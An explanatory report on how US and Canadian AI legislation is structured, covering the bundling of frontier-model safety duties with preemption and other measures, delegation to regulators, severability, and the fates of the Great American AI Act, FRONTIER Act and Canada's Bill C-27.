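# How AI Statutes Are Put Together: Combining Frontier-Model Oversight with Other Powers, Delegating to Regulators, and Separating the Parts

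## What do bundling, delegation and separability mean in an AI statute?

An AI statute is a law that puts duties on the companies and public bodies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. One family of these laws, which began in the United States with a California act of September 2025, covers only the developers of the most capable general systems. Legislators may bundle these rules with measures that could have been separate bills, so that members vote on everything together. They may also delegate much of the detail to a regulator. Separability is whether a court or a later legislature can keep one part of the law and drop another.

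The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state to legislate on frontier AI, after California and then New York with its RAISE Act. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte. The provisions described below are from the July version.

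### Frontier models and the duties on their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters rely on the computing power used in training instead. The California and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act all set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations), counting later rounds of training as well as the first. The model must also be a "foundation model", trained on broad data and able to do a wide range of tasks, so a huge system that only forecasts the weather would not qualify.

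With a computing threshold, a company can tell before training starts whether the law will apply. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and must consider whether developers can tell early if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this.

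Some definitions also depend on the developer's size. California reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) uses both revenue and AI development costs, measured over three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in costs, and a very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in costs. The European Union's AI Act uses another term, general-purpose AI model, for a model that can perform many distinct tasks, and puts extra duties on the most powerful of them, the models "with systemic risk".

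The American laws aim at catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

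The basic duty is to write and publish a safety framework explaining how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) from theft, and decides whether to release a model. California's large developers must also comply with their frameworks, so a company that breaks its own stated procedure violates the law.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. California gives them 15 days, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal texts by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Despite similar wording, the texts also differ on what counts as an incident. California counts the theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, while the FRONTIER Act counts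 the theft itself.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber had passed, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The FRONTIER Act would go beyond compliance checks for very large developers by having a federally licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization, judge whether their precautions are adequate. Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

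Whistleblower protection forbids a company to punish staff who report violations. The Great American AI Act, an earlier House discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have given a mistreated worker reinstatement and double back pay, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

Orders to correct or stop are the strongest measure, and Future of Privacy Forum's list of what the three state laws have in common doesn't include them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require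 developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems; WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) covers both bills. The two would work better together, because an order to stop a model is of little use if its developer can't stop it.

### What else goes into the same bill

Few legislatures have passed frontier-model duties on their own. Even California's short act also calls for a public computing cluster, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Great American AI Act covered much more. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) attributes this partly to its sponsors adding text from older bipartisan bills. Besides the frontier duties, the act included research funding, teacher training, cybersecurity grants and a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech. It also regulated uses of AI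 by raising penalties for fraud that involves AI and requiring employers to disclose AI's part in mass layoffs.

Frontier-model oversight is also often combined with child safety rules. Utah's HB 286 would have required a public safety plan from large frontier developers and a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House's own proposals to Congress also addressed copyright, including collective licensing for rights holders. The House draft left that out, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals.

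The companion provision that causes the most trouble is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models specifically. It included a sunset clause, so the ban would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Preemption can also be partial. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

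### Who writes the details

Primary legislation is law that the legislature itself passes. In the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, for example, Parliament set a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit on British streets with regular street lighting. Delegated legislation is law that a minister, commission or agency makes under a power the legislature gave them. In 2022 Welsh ministers used a power in the same Act to lower the limit in Wales to 20 by order, without a new Act.

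AI laws divide the work in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would itself list the subjects that a safety framework must cover, then give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write regulations setting the minimum requirements for each. A skeleton provision, by contrast, creates a power and leaves nearly all of its content to delegated legislation. An example would be a clause that told a minister only to "make regulations about the safety of frontier models".

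In Britain, a Henry VIII power lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament by delegated legislation. The FRONTIER Act has a similar but narrower power, under which the Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the statute's computing and money thresholds. California kept that decision for its legislature, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions.

### Four vehicles

A comprehensive act deals with many AI questions in one law, as the EU AI Act does with its rules for both models and uses. A standalone bill, such as Illinois's SB 315, deals only with frontier-model oversight.

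A host bill is a bill on another subject to which legislators add an AI provision. In 2025 members of Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. PYMNTS reported that a later attempt to attach the moratorium to the annual defence bill also failed.

In the fourth arrangement, sponsors draft a package together and file it as several bills. Obernolte and Trahan did this with the Great American AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act contains the safety rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The boundaries are loose because sponsors can merge split bills again before a final vote.

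### Three senses of "separable"

Part of a law is separable if it can stand without the others, which can mean three things. A part is politically separable if it could pass alone. It is legally separable if it survives when a court strikes down another part. Under the doctrine of severability, a court removes an invalid provision and keeps the rest in force. A part is practically separable if it works alone.

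Suppose a bill has three sections. The first requires developers to report safety incidents to a regulator, the second requires auditors to check those reports every year, and the third forbids states from passing their own AI laws. Most legislators like the first two sections and accept the third only to win industry's support. The bill also has a clause under which courts must keep as much of it as they can if they strike down any part.

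| Section | Could it pass alone? | Does it stay in force if a court strikes down another section? | Does it work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit duty | Yes | Yes | No, because auditors would have no reports to check |
| Ban on state laws | No | Yes | Yes |

If a court strikes down the reporting duty, the audit duty remains law but has nothing to act on. The ban also remains and still works, so the states cannot fill the gap. Almost no legislator would have voted for that result, which arises because each remaining section is separable in one sense but not in another.

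Drafters can address the legal sense of separability with a severability clause. The broad AI bill published by Sen. Blackburn's office, for example, has a severability section directly after its preemption section. Such a clause cannot make the parts of a statute work independently in practice, so an audit would still not be useful without reports.

With AI, the practical difficulty often comes from technical entanglement, where one provision depends on another because the technologies they regulate are connected. A firm that sells hiring software built on another company's model may have to document how the system behaves, which it can do only if the model's developer shares what it knows. The same connection blurs the line between rules about use and rules about development, which preemption clauses are meant to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum observed of the June draft that a state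 chatbot law looks like a rule about use, but a court might treat it as a rule about development if compliance means changing how a developer trains or tests the model.

### The case for each side

Supporters of a single bill argue that it allows common definitions and political trades. If one section defines "frontier model" for the whole act, developers do not face several tests for the same thing. A large bill also lets legislators seek audits and incident reports in exchange for the single national rulebook that industry groups want.

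Those who prefer separate bills argue that a narrow bill goes through fewer committees and that disagreement over one measure cannot delay the others. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, shows how one disputed measure can weaken support for a bundle. He rated the Great American AI Act the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged the draft net-negative overall because of its preemption clause. There is less evidence so far that separate bills move faster. By mid-September 2026, several of the split House bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the floor.

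## Why do legislators combine AI measures in one bill or split them?

Legislators combine measures mainly to trade votes. A measure that most members oppose can pass if its supporters agree to back someone else's unpopular measure, and putting both in one bill holds each side to the agreement. Legislators split measures mainly because each committee controls certain subjects, so a bill on many subjects needs the cooperation of many committee chairs.

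### How vote trading works

Suppose a legislature has three equal blocs, and a bill needs the votes of two. The safety bloc cares most about overseeing frontier models. The industry bloc cares most about preemption, because it wants a single set of national rules. The states' rights bloc dislikes both measures. The table shows what each bloc would gain or lose as scores, and a bloc votes for any bill that gives it a total above zero.

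| Bill | Safety bloc | Industry bloc | States' rights bloc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier oversight alone | +3 | −1 | −1 | Fails |
| Preemption alone | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fails |
| Copyright measure alone | +1 | −3 | +1 | Passes |
| Oversight and preemption | +2 | +2 | −2 | Passes |
| All three measures | +3 | −1 | −1 | Fails |

Legislators may combine two measures when neither would pass alone. In a simple example with three voting blocs, only the safety bloc favors oversight and only the industry bloc favors preemption, so each measure fails as a separate bill. In a joint bill, the safety bloc gains 3 from oversight and loses 1 from preemption, while the industry bloc gains 3 from preemption and loses 1 from oversight. Both have a net gain of 2, so they support the joint bill and outvote the states' rights bloc.

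Suppose the sponsors add a copyright measure, such as a duty to pay authors whose work a company uses in training. Two blocs like this measure a little, so it would pass alone. In the joint bill, it lowers the industry bloc's total by 3 points, to −1. It raises the states' rights bloc's total by a point, but that total is still −1. Only the safety bloc votes yes, so the joint bill fails, though it would have passed without the copyright measure.

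The blocs could try to make the same trade by promising to vote for each other's bills. But once the oversight law passed, the safety bloc would do better by voting against preemption, and the industry bloc knows this. Combining the measures in one bill removes that incentive because they pass or fail together.

The trade can still fail if members can amend the bill. The safety and states' rights blocs would each gain a point by deleting preemption, but oversight, left alone in the bill, would then fail. A safety bloc that looked ahead would vote to keep preemption, but its members would have to defend that vote to constituents who dislike preemption. Sponsors of a bundle therefore try to limit amendments. In the US House, majority leaders can usually do this through the rule that sets the terms of debate for each bill. Senate leaders have less control.

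Scholars disagree about whether such trades are good for the public. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), argued that trading lets a minority with a strong interest prevail over a majority that barely cares. William Riker and Steven Brams replied in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that trades can also harm legislators who take no part in them. They showed that a series of trades, each good for the members who made it, can leave every member worse off. In the example, the states' rights bloc loses 2 points from a bargain it did not join.

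The example also assumes that the value of one measure doesn't depend on the other, which is unrealistic for AI. Federal duties burden a developer more if they add to California's than if they replace them. That helps explain why a company might propose its own regulation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shared with members of Congress. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and admit outside evaluators. In return, the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

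### Preemption without the trade, 2025

In 2025 supporters of preemption tried to pass it by putting it in bills that members wanted for other reasons, without giving anything to supporters of frontier oversight.

In May the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her vote shows that an unpopular measure can also pass in a large bill because some members don't notice it.

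The Senate took up the bill under budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets it pass tax and spending measures with a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. To stop senators from using reconciliation for other business, the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its real purpose. If the objection is valid, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which objections are valid.

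A plain ban on state AI laws would have been hard to defend under the Senate's Byrd rule because it would not change federal spending or revenue. Senate sponsors rewrote it to require states to suspend their AI laws if they wanted a share of new federal broadband funds. The parliamentarian accepted a version of this, but the change weakened the measure because a state could keep its laws by giving up the money.

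The moratorium then failed for political reasons. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and performers' rights in their own likeness. She soon withdrew her support, arguing that Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before it stopped the states from acting. Senators can offer a long series of amendments to a reconciliation bill just before the final vote, so opponents could force a separate vote on the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because the moratorium's chief Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. But the result shows how quickly a bundled measure can be defeated when members vote on it separately.

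House Republican leaders made the second attempt at preemption through the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2026. Congress passes this bill every year, which makes it attractive to sponsors of measures that can't pass alone. The leaders gave up in early December 2025. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. If he is right, supporters of preemption need a coalition that can pass it through Congress.

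Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts the Great American AI Act as the third attempt at preemption in Congress. The Act was the first of the three to combine preemption with detailed federal duties on frontier developers in one bill.

### How committees pull bills apart

The House divides subjects among its standing committees. When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker sends it to a primary committee and may also send it to others, each of which considers only the provisions on its own subjects. A committee may hold hearings on the bill before its markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House.

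A committee chair can usually stop a bill by never scheduling a markup. The Speaker can set a deadline or take the bill to the floor without the committee, but a Speaker who did this often would anger the chairs whose support he or she needs. Each new subject in a bill can therefore add another chair able to delay it.

AI touches an unusual number of subjects. The bipartisan AI task force that the House set up in the previous Congress had 24 members from 20 committees, according to a statement from its leaders quoted by PYMNTS. Splitting a package lets sponsors send each part to a single committee, perhaps one they sit on. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, which handles many technology bills, as DLA Piper notes. Obernolte also sits on the Science, Space and Technology Committee.

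The disadvantage of splitting a bill is that members no longer have to accept one measure to get another. Sponsors can restore that trade only by rejoining the parts after the committees have finished.

### What research on omnibus bills has found

Political scientists call a bill that combines many subjects an omnibus bill. Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001) examined major bills in Congress from 1949 to 1994 and counted a bill as omnibus if it was unusually long and covered several policy areas. Such bills became much more common from the 1970s on. Krutz argued that party leaders used them to help pass measures that would have struggled alone. His *Getting Around Gridlock* (2000) also linked omnibus bills to higher legislative output.

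Barbara Sinclair's *Unorthodox Lawmaking* (1997, with later editions) compared major measures from selected Congresses since the 1960s. She found that three once-unusual practices had become ordinary: referring a bill to several committees, rewriting it after the committees finished, and packaging it with others. Measures handled in these ways were also more likely to become law. The practices may not have caused that success, because leaders give the most attention to bills that have to pass, such as budgets.

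The finding matters for AI because a bundle's chance of passing depends on what it contains. A spending bill passes because the government needs money by a deadline, and other measures can pass with it. A bundle made only of AI measures has no such deadline, so legislators have to vote for it because of the measures themselves. Krutz's data also end more than thirty years ago, before Congress became as partisan as it is now.

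*Unorthodox Lawmaking, Unorthodox Rulemaking* (2015), by Abbe Gluck, Anne Joseph O'Connell and Rosa Po, argues that large statutes often give overlapping powers to several agencies, while courts still interpret them as if Congress had followed the textbook process. Its examples include two 2010 laws, the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation. This weakens one argument for a single AI bill, that it produces consistent rules. Sponsors who combine text from several committees must still reconcile it, and they may not have time.

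### One draft, four titles

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before introducing it. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported the 269-page draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists its four titles: frontier AI governance; workforce; cybersecurity; and research, development and international cooperation.

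The first title contained the main trade. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and pay licensed auditors to check them twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In exchange, industry would have gotten the three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* cites a document from Trahan's office that named some of the affected laws, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the office described as "federalized", and a California statute requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

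The other titles contained less disputed measures. According to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the workforce title would have had the Labor Department publish job forecasts for at least 15 occupations that AI is likely to affect. The research title would have created a permanent national pool of computing power and data for researchers, called the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust rules, and the cybersecurity title would have extended it to 2035. Roll Call reports that a long-term renewal of that law had stalled partly because some members objected to the federal cybersecurity agency. Adding the renewal to the AI bill gave it another chance to pass and gave security-minded members a reason to support the bill.

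These additions won some goodwill. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, liked the education and workforce measures but objected to the "aggressive" audits. Two other industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft.

The trade mostly failed to win over safety advocates, who objected to preemption more than they valued the audits and frameworks. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because he thought its protections didn't justify blocking state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states sent a letter opposing the three-year freeze.

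The most damaging reaction came from House Democrats. The leaders of their commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, saying that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of those leaders, Ted Lieu of California, had worked with Obernolte to combine AI measures in one bill only weeks earlier. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) announced their American Leadership in AI Act on 27 April. The bill brought together more than 20 bipartisan proposals on subjects such as standards, research, federal use of AI, and education. Neither preemption nor frontier duties was among its six stated priorities. Lieu evidently had no objection to large AI bills as such, but he objected to this one, in which preemption was the most disputed provision.

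### Splitting the draft

According to Saxena, the draft could have gone to as many as eight committees if it had been filed as one bill. Its sponsors split it instead, but accounts differ on how many bills there were and whether the FRONTIER Act was one of them.

Saxena reported in September that the sponsors had split the draft into eleven bills, that eleven bills had cleared the Science Committee in July, and that the frontier safety rules were in a separate bill. The committee's own records show that ten bills cleared. *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, from the House Science Committee Republicans, lists them by number, and *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, from the committee's Democrats, lists the same ten. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) dates the meeting to 25 June rather than July.

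The FRONTIER Act wasn't among the ten because Obernolte and Trahan introduced it four weeks later, on 23 July, as H.R. 9925. House records show that the Speaker referred it to Energy and Commerce, and also to Science for the provisions within that committee's jurisdiction. As of 9 September, neither committee had acted on it. The press figure of eleven may come from adding the FRONTIER Act to the ten bills.

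"Split" describes only part of what happened, because some of the ten bills were older than the draft. The NSF AI Education Act, for example, dates from 2025. The sponsors had put existing bills into the draft, and the committee then took them up separately again. At least five of the ten cover the same subjects as sections of the draft: the federal AI standards center, the research resource, AI teaching in schools, scholarships, and templates for documenting models.

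These measures advanced easily when separated from preemption and frontier duties. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on the standards center unanimously and the bill on the research resource 29 to 0. Only two members voted against any of the measures, one on school AI literacy and one on measuring the energy and water that data centers use.

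A narrow bill can avoid an argument about preemption, but the committee still reached this agreement partly by leaving out or postponing other disputes. Members withdrew nine amendments and lost two more in recorded votes. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said that the majority had threatened to pull the data center bill if she offered an amendment on how data centers affect nearby communities, so she didn't offer it. Obernolte proposed raising the standards center's budget from $20 million a year to $100 million, the figure in the June draft, and then withdrew the proposal. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to settle the amount later and said he didn't want to undermine the bill's progress.

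Splitting the draft also changed the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the June draft, the center would have licensed the private auditors and received their reports. The Science Committee's bill forbids it to regulate, make rules or enforce them, preserving the institute's traditional role as an adviser. The FRONTIER Act has the new Under Secretary of Commerce license the auditors instead. If Congress passed only the Science Committee's bill, the center could study frontier models, but nobody in the government would have power over their developers.

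### What the FRONTIER Act kept and dropped

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* describes the FRONTIER Act as an updated version of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the June draft, revised over seven weeks of comments. The bill has nine sections, according to the sponsors' summary, and drops the fraud penalties, the study of government pressure on AI companies and the workforce measures. It also drops whistleblower protection, which is part of frontier oversight in both California's law and the June draft. A different House committee handles most labor protections, which may be why the sponsors left whistleblower protection out. When sponsors divide a package by committee, a part that supports the others may end up in a different bill or in none.

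The preemption clause became narrower. It had covered all state laws aimed at AI development, but now it would only stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The federal government would have its own rules in roughly the same areas. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no expiry date, so the states might lose these powers permanently.

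Safety groups found this a much better trade. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had publicly judged the June draft harmful overall because of preemption, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought it would be hard to pass. Encode AI, an advocacy group, called it meaningfully better than the draft. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted assurance that state laws would stay in force until the federal rules replacing them were ready. Trahan's office chose which reactions to publish, so they aren't a fair sample of opinion. Bullock's praise carries more weight because he had criticized the earlier draft.

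Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had backed the June draft so that its sponsors could develop a better bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). On this account, the broad draft was an opening offer, published to find out what each group would accept.

In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the separate parts could be recombined into one bill eligible for a floor vote in December. The plan would have let each committee approve the parts it controlled before the full House voted on everything at once, so members who wanted the research money would also have had to accept the frontier rules and preemption.

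### After the November election

The election changed which votes the sponsors needed. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the next House and 56 of the 100 in the next Senate. On 19 November Trahan published her outline with floor preemption. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, her new version would also expand incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audit duties for developers when they use AI to build its own successors with little human involvement, a practice called recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

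The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a rival bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill, as described in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. States could adopt stronger rules. Beyer said the sponsors were still writing the text in coordination with the committees that have jurisdiction.

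| Proposal in 2026 | Main federal duties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, 4 June | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits twice a year, whistleblower protection | Blocks laws aimed at AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Frameworks, incident reports, annual audits, continuing assessment of the largest developers, emergency orders | Blocks new state duties on developers in three areas |
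| Trahan's rewrite, November | The July duties, with wider incident reporting and new rules on recursive self-improvement | Blocks only state laws weaker than the federal one |
| SAFE AI Act outline, 19 November | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency powers | Leaves states free to set stronger rules |

Across the three versions that Trahan helped write, preemption shrank and the federal duties mostly grew, which makes the bargain worse for industry. In the worked example, the industry bloc needs more than 1 point from preemption to offset its loss from oversight. A federal minimum that states can exceed may not provide that. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said on 1 December that the real question was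 whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not". Under Trahan's rewrite, a company could still face stricter rules in California than in Texas.

Trahan may be able to do without industry's supporters in the House, but that would be harder in the Senate or at the White House. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this is probably achievable. He considers the president's veto the harder obstacle, since Trump opposes binding AI regulation and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members. By Lau and colleagues' figures, that would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong standalone bill would get so many votes, so he suggests starting with measures that might have broad support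 by themselves, such as whistleblower protection, incident reporting to Congress and restrictions on chip exports to China. A two-thirds threshold favors measures that few members strongly oppose, so passing frontier rules may require dropping preemption, weakening the duties, or both.

Blackburn's Senate draft is broader than the House one. It combines preemption and frontier duties with online child safety, limits on internet platforms' legal immunity, and protection for performers against AI copies of their voices and faces. This answers her 2025 objection, because the protections she wanted Congress to pass before preemption would become law at the same time. The draft also has more potential opponents. A platform company that would welcome one set of rules for AI developers might still fight the bill to keep its immunity.

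The House or Senate can also deal with divided jurisdiction by setting up a select committee, which is a temporary committee for a particular subject. How much it helps with legislation depends on its powers. In 2002 the House had a select committee assemble the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security from the recommendations of about a dozen standing committees. The select committee on climate change that the House set up in 2007 could hold hearings but couldn't write bills, so the existing committees kept their jurisdiction.

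Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor found in November that some members due to lead committees were lobbying against a new panel to keep control of their subjects. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. Without such a committee, the next sponsor of a broad AI bill will face the same choice as Obernolte and Trahan.

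Like any other bill, the FRONTIER Act and the ten Science Committee bills will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it will need a new referral and another committee vote. Four of the ten have probably lapsed once already. Axios (2024) reported that the same committee approved bills with the same names in September 2024, a few months before the previous Congress ended.

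## What happens to frontier rules that share a bill with contested measures?

AI rules that share a bill with contested measures can die with them, as Canada's did in January 2025 after the accompanying privacy reform stalled in committee. Sharing a bill can also help, as it did in the European Union, where rules for general-purpose models passed as part of a larger act that most governments wanted, although three of the largest governments had opposed the model rules. In California, the governor vetoed one frontier bill that included a public computing cluster and signed another that also did, so the cluster seems to have made little difference.

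### Canada: an AI act behind a privacy reform

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Its first part would have replaced the privacy law for private companies, and its second would have set up a tribunal to hear privacy appeals. Both came from an earlier bill, C-11, which died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called an election in August 2021. The third part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was new.

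The AI act would have covered "high-impact" systems. Anyone responsible for one would have had to assess its risks, take steps against harm and biased results, monitor those steps, keep records and publish a plain description of the system. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" and the details of most duties to regulations. Members of Parliament couldn't tell from the text whether the act would apply to a hiring tool, a chatbot or a system that ranks hospital patients. In its March 2023 companion paper, the government expected the first regulations to take about two years after the bill passed.

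The bill as introduced had no special rules for the most capable models. In autumn 2023, industry minister François-Philippe Champagne proposed amendments that would have listed the classes of high-impact systems in the act itself and put separate duties on developers of general-purpose systems. These amendments were the closest Canada came to frontier rules, and the committee never voted on them.

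Opposition members wanted to vote on the AI part separately. Standing Order 69.1 of Canada's House of Commons allows this in some cases. If a government bill changes several acts and no common element connects them, the Speaker may divide the question at second reading, when members vote on the bill's principle before a committee studies it, and at third reading, the final vote. A member read out the rule on 22 November 2022, according to the debates republished on openparliament.ca (2022).

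The government and opposition disagreed about what counts as a common element. Opposition members argued that privacy law had nothing to do with regulating a new industry, and that only one clause of the AI act referred to the rest of the bill. The government replied that all three parts protected Canadians' privacy from the risks of AI, so members should consider them together. In the 28 November ruling, published by openparliament.ca, the Speaker accepted that the parts shared a broad theme but found that this wasn't enough for a single vote. The single cross-reference only gave "personal information" the same meaning in both places. The Speaker ordered one vote on the two privacy parts and another on the AI act. If the House had rejected either, the Speaker would have had the bill reprinted without it.

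A divided vote has limited effect because the whole bill still goes to committee. Elizabeth May, a Green member, told the House the same day that a separate vote wasn't "good enough" because the committee might not be able to concentrate on the AI provisions, according to openparliament.ca. A government member made the same point about the rule's reach in a 2026 dispute over a budget bill, according to a ruling on openparliament.ca. The Senate's rules don't even provide for separate votes on parts of a bill, according to a Speaker's ruling published in *One Canadian Economy Bill* (Senate of Canada, 2025).

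In April 2023 the House approved both halves of C-27 in separate votes. One passed 205 to 109, with every party except the Conservatives in favour (openparliament.ca, *2nd reading of Bill C-27*). Conservative Rick Perkins then moved to split the bill into three, arguing that "it really is three separate bills" (openparliament.ca). When members debated the split in November 2023, according to openparliament.ca (2023), Conservatives called the AI act weak and outdated and warned that it could delay the privacy reform. Liberals accused them of obstruction. The bill was not split.

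The industry committee began hearings in September 2023 and started voting on individual clauses in April 2024. Committees usually take clauses in order, so the privacy parts came first, and members never reached the AI act. From late September 2024, a dispute over government documents blocked most business in the House. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every government bill that hadn't passed.

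The order of the clauses hurt the AI act, since a separate bill could have had its own hearings and votes. But a separate bill might still have failed. Academics, civil society groups and companies had all criticized the AI act, partly because it left so much to regulations. Once the House was blocked, a separate bill would have been stuck too. The privacy reform had already failed once without any AI provisions, so AI can't be the only reason it failed again.

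Canada has since handled these subjects separately. Mark Carney's government, elected in April 2025, appointed a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said he would put less emphasis on regulation and treated privacy reform as separate work. In December 2025 the justice minister introduced Bill C-16, a criminal law bill that would extend the offence of sharing intimate images without consent to sexual deepfakes. Neither step imposed duties on frontier-model developers.

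### California: one cluster, two outcomes

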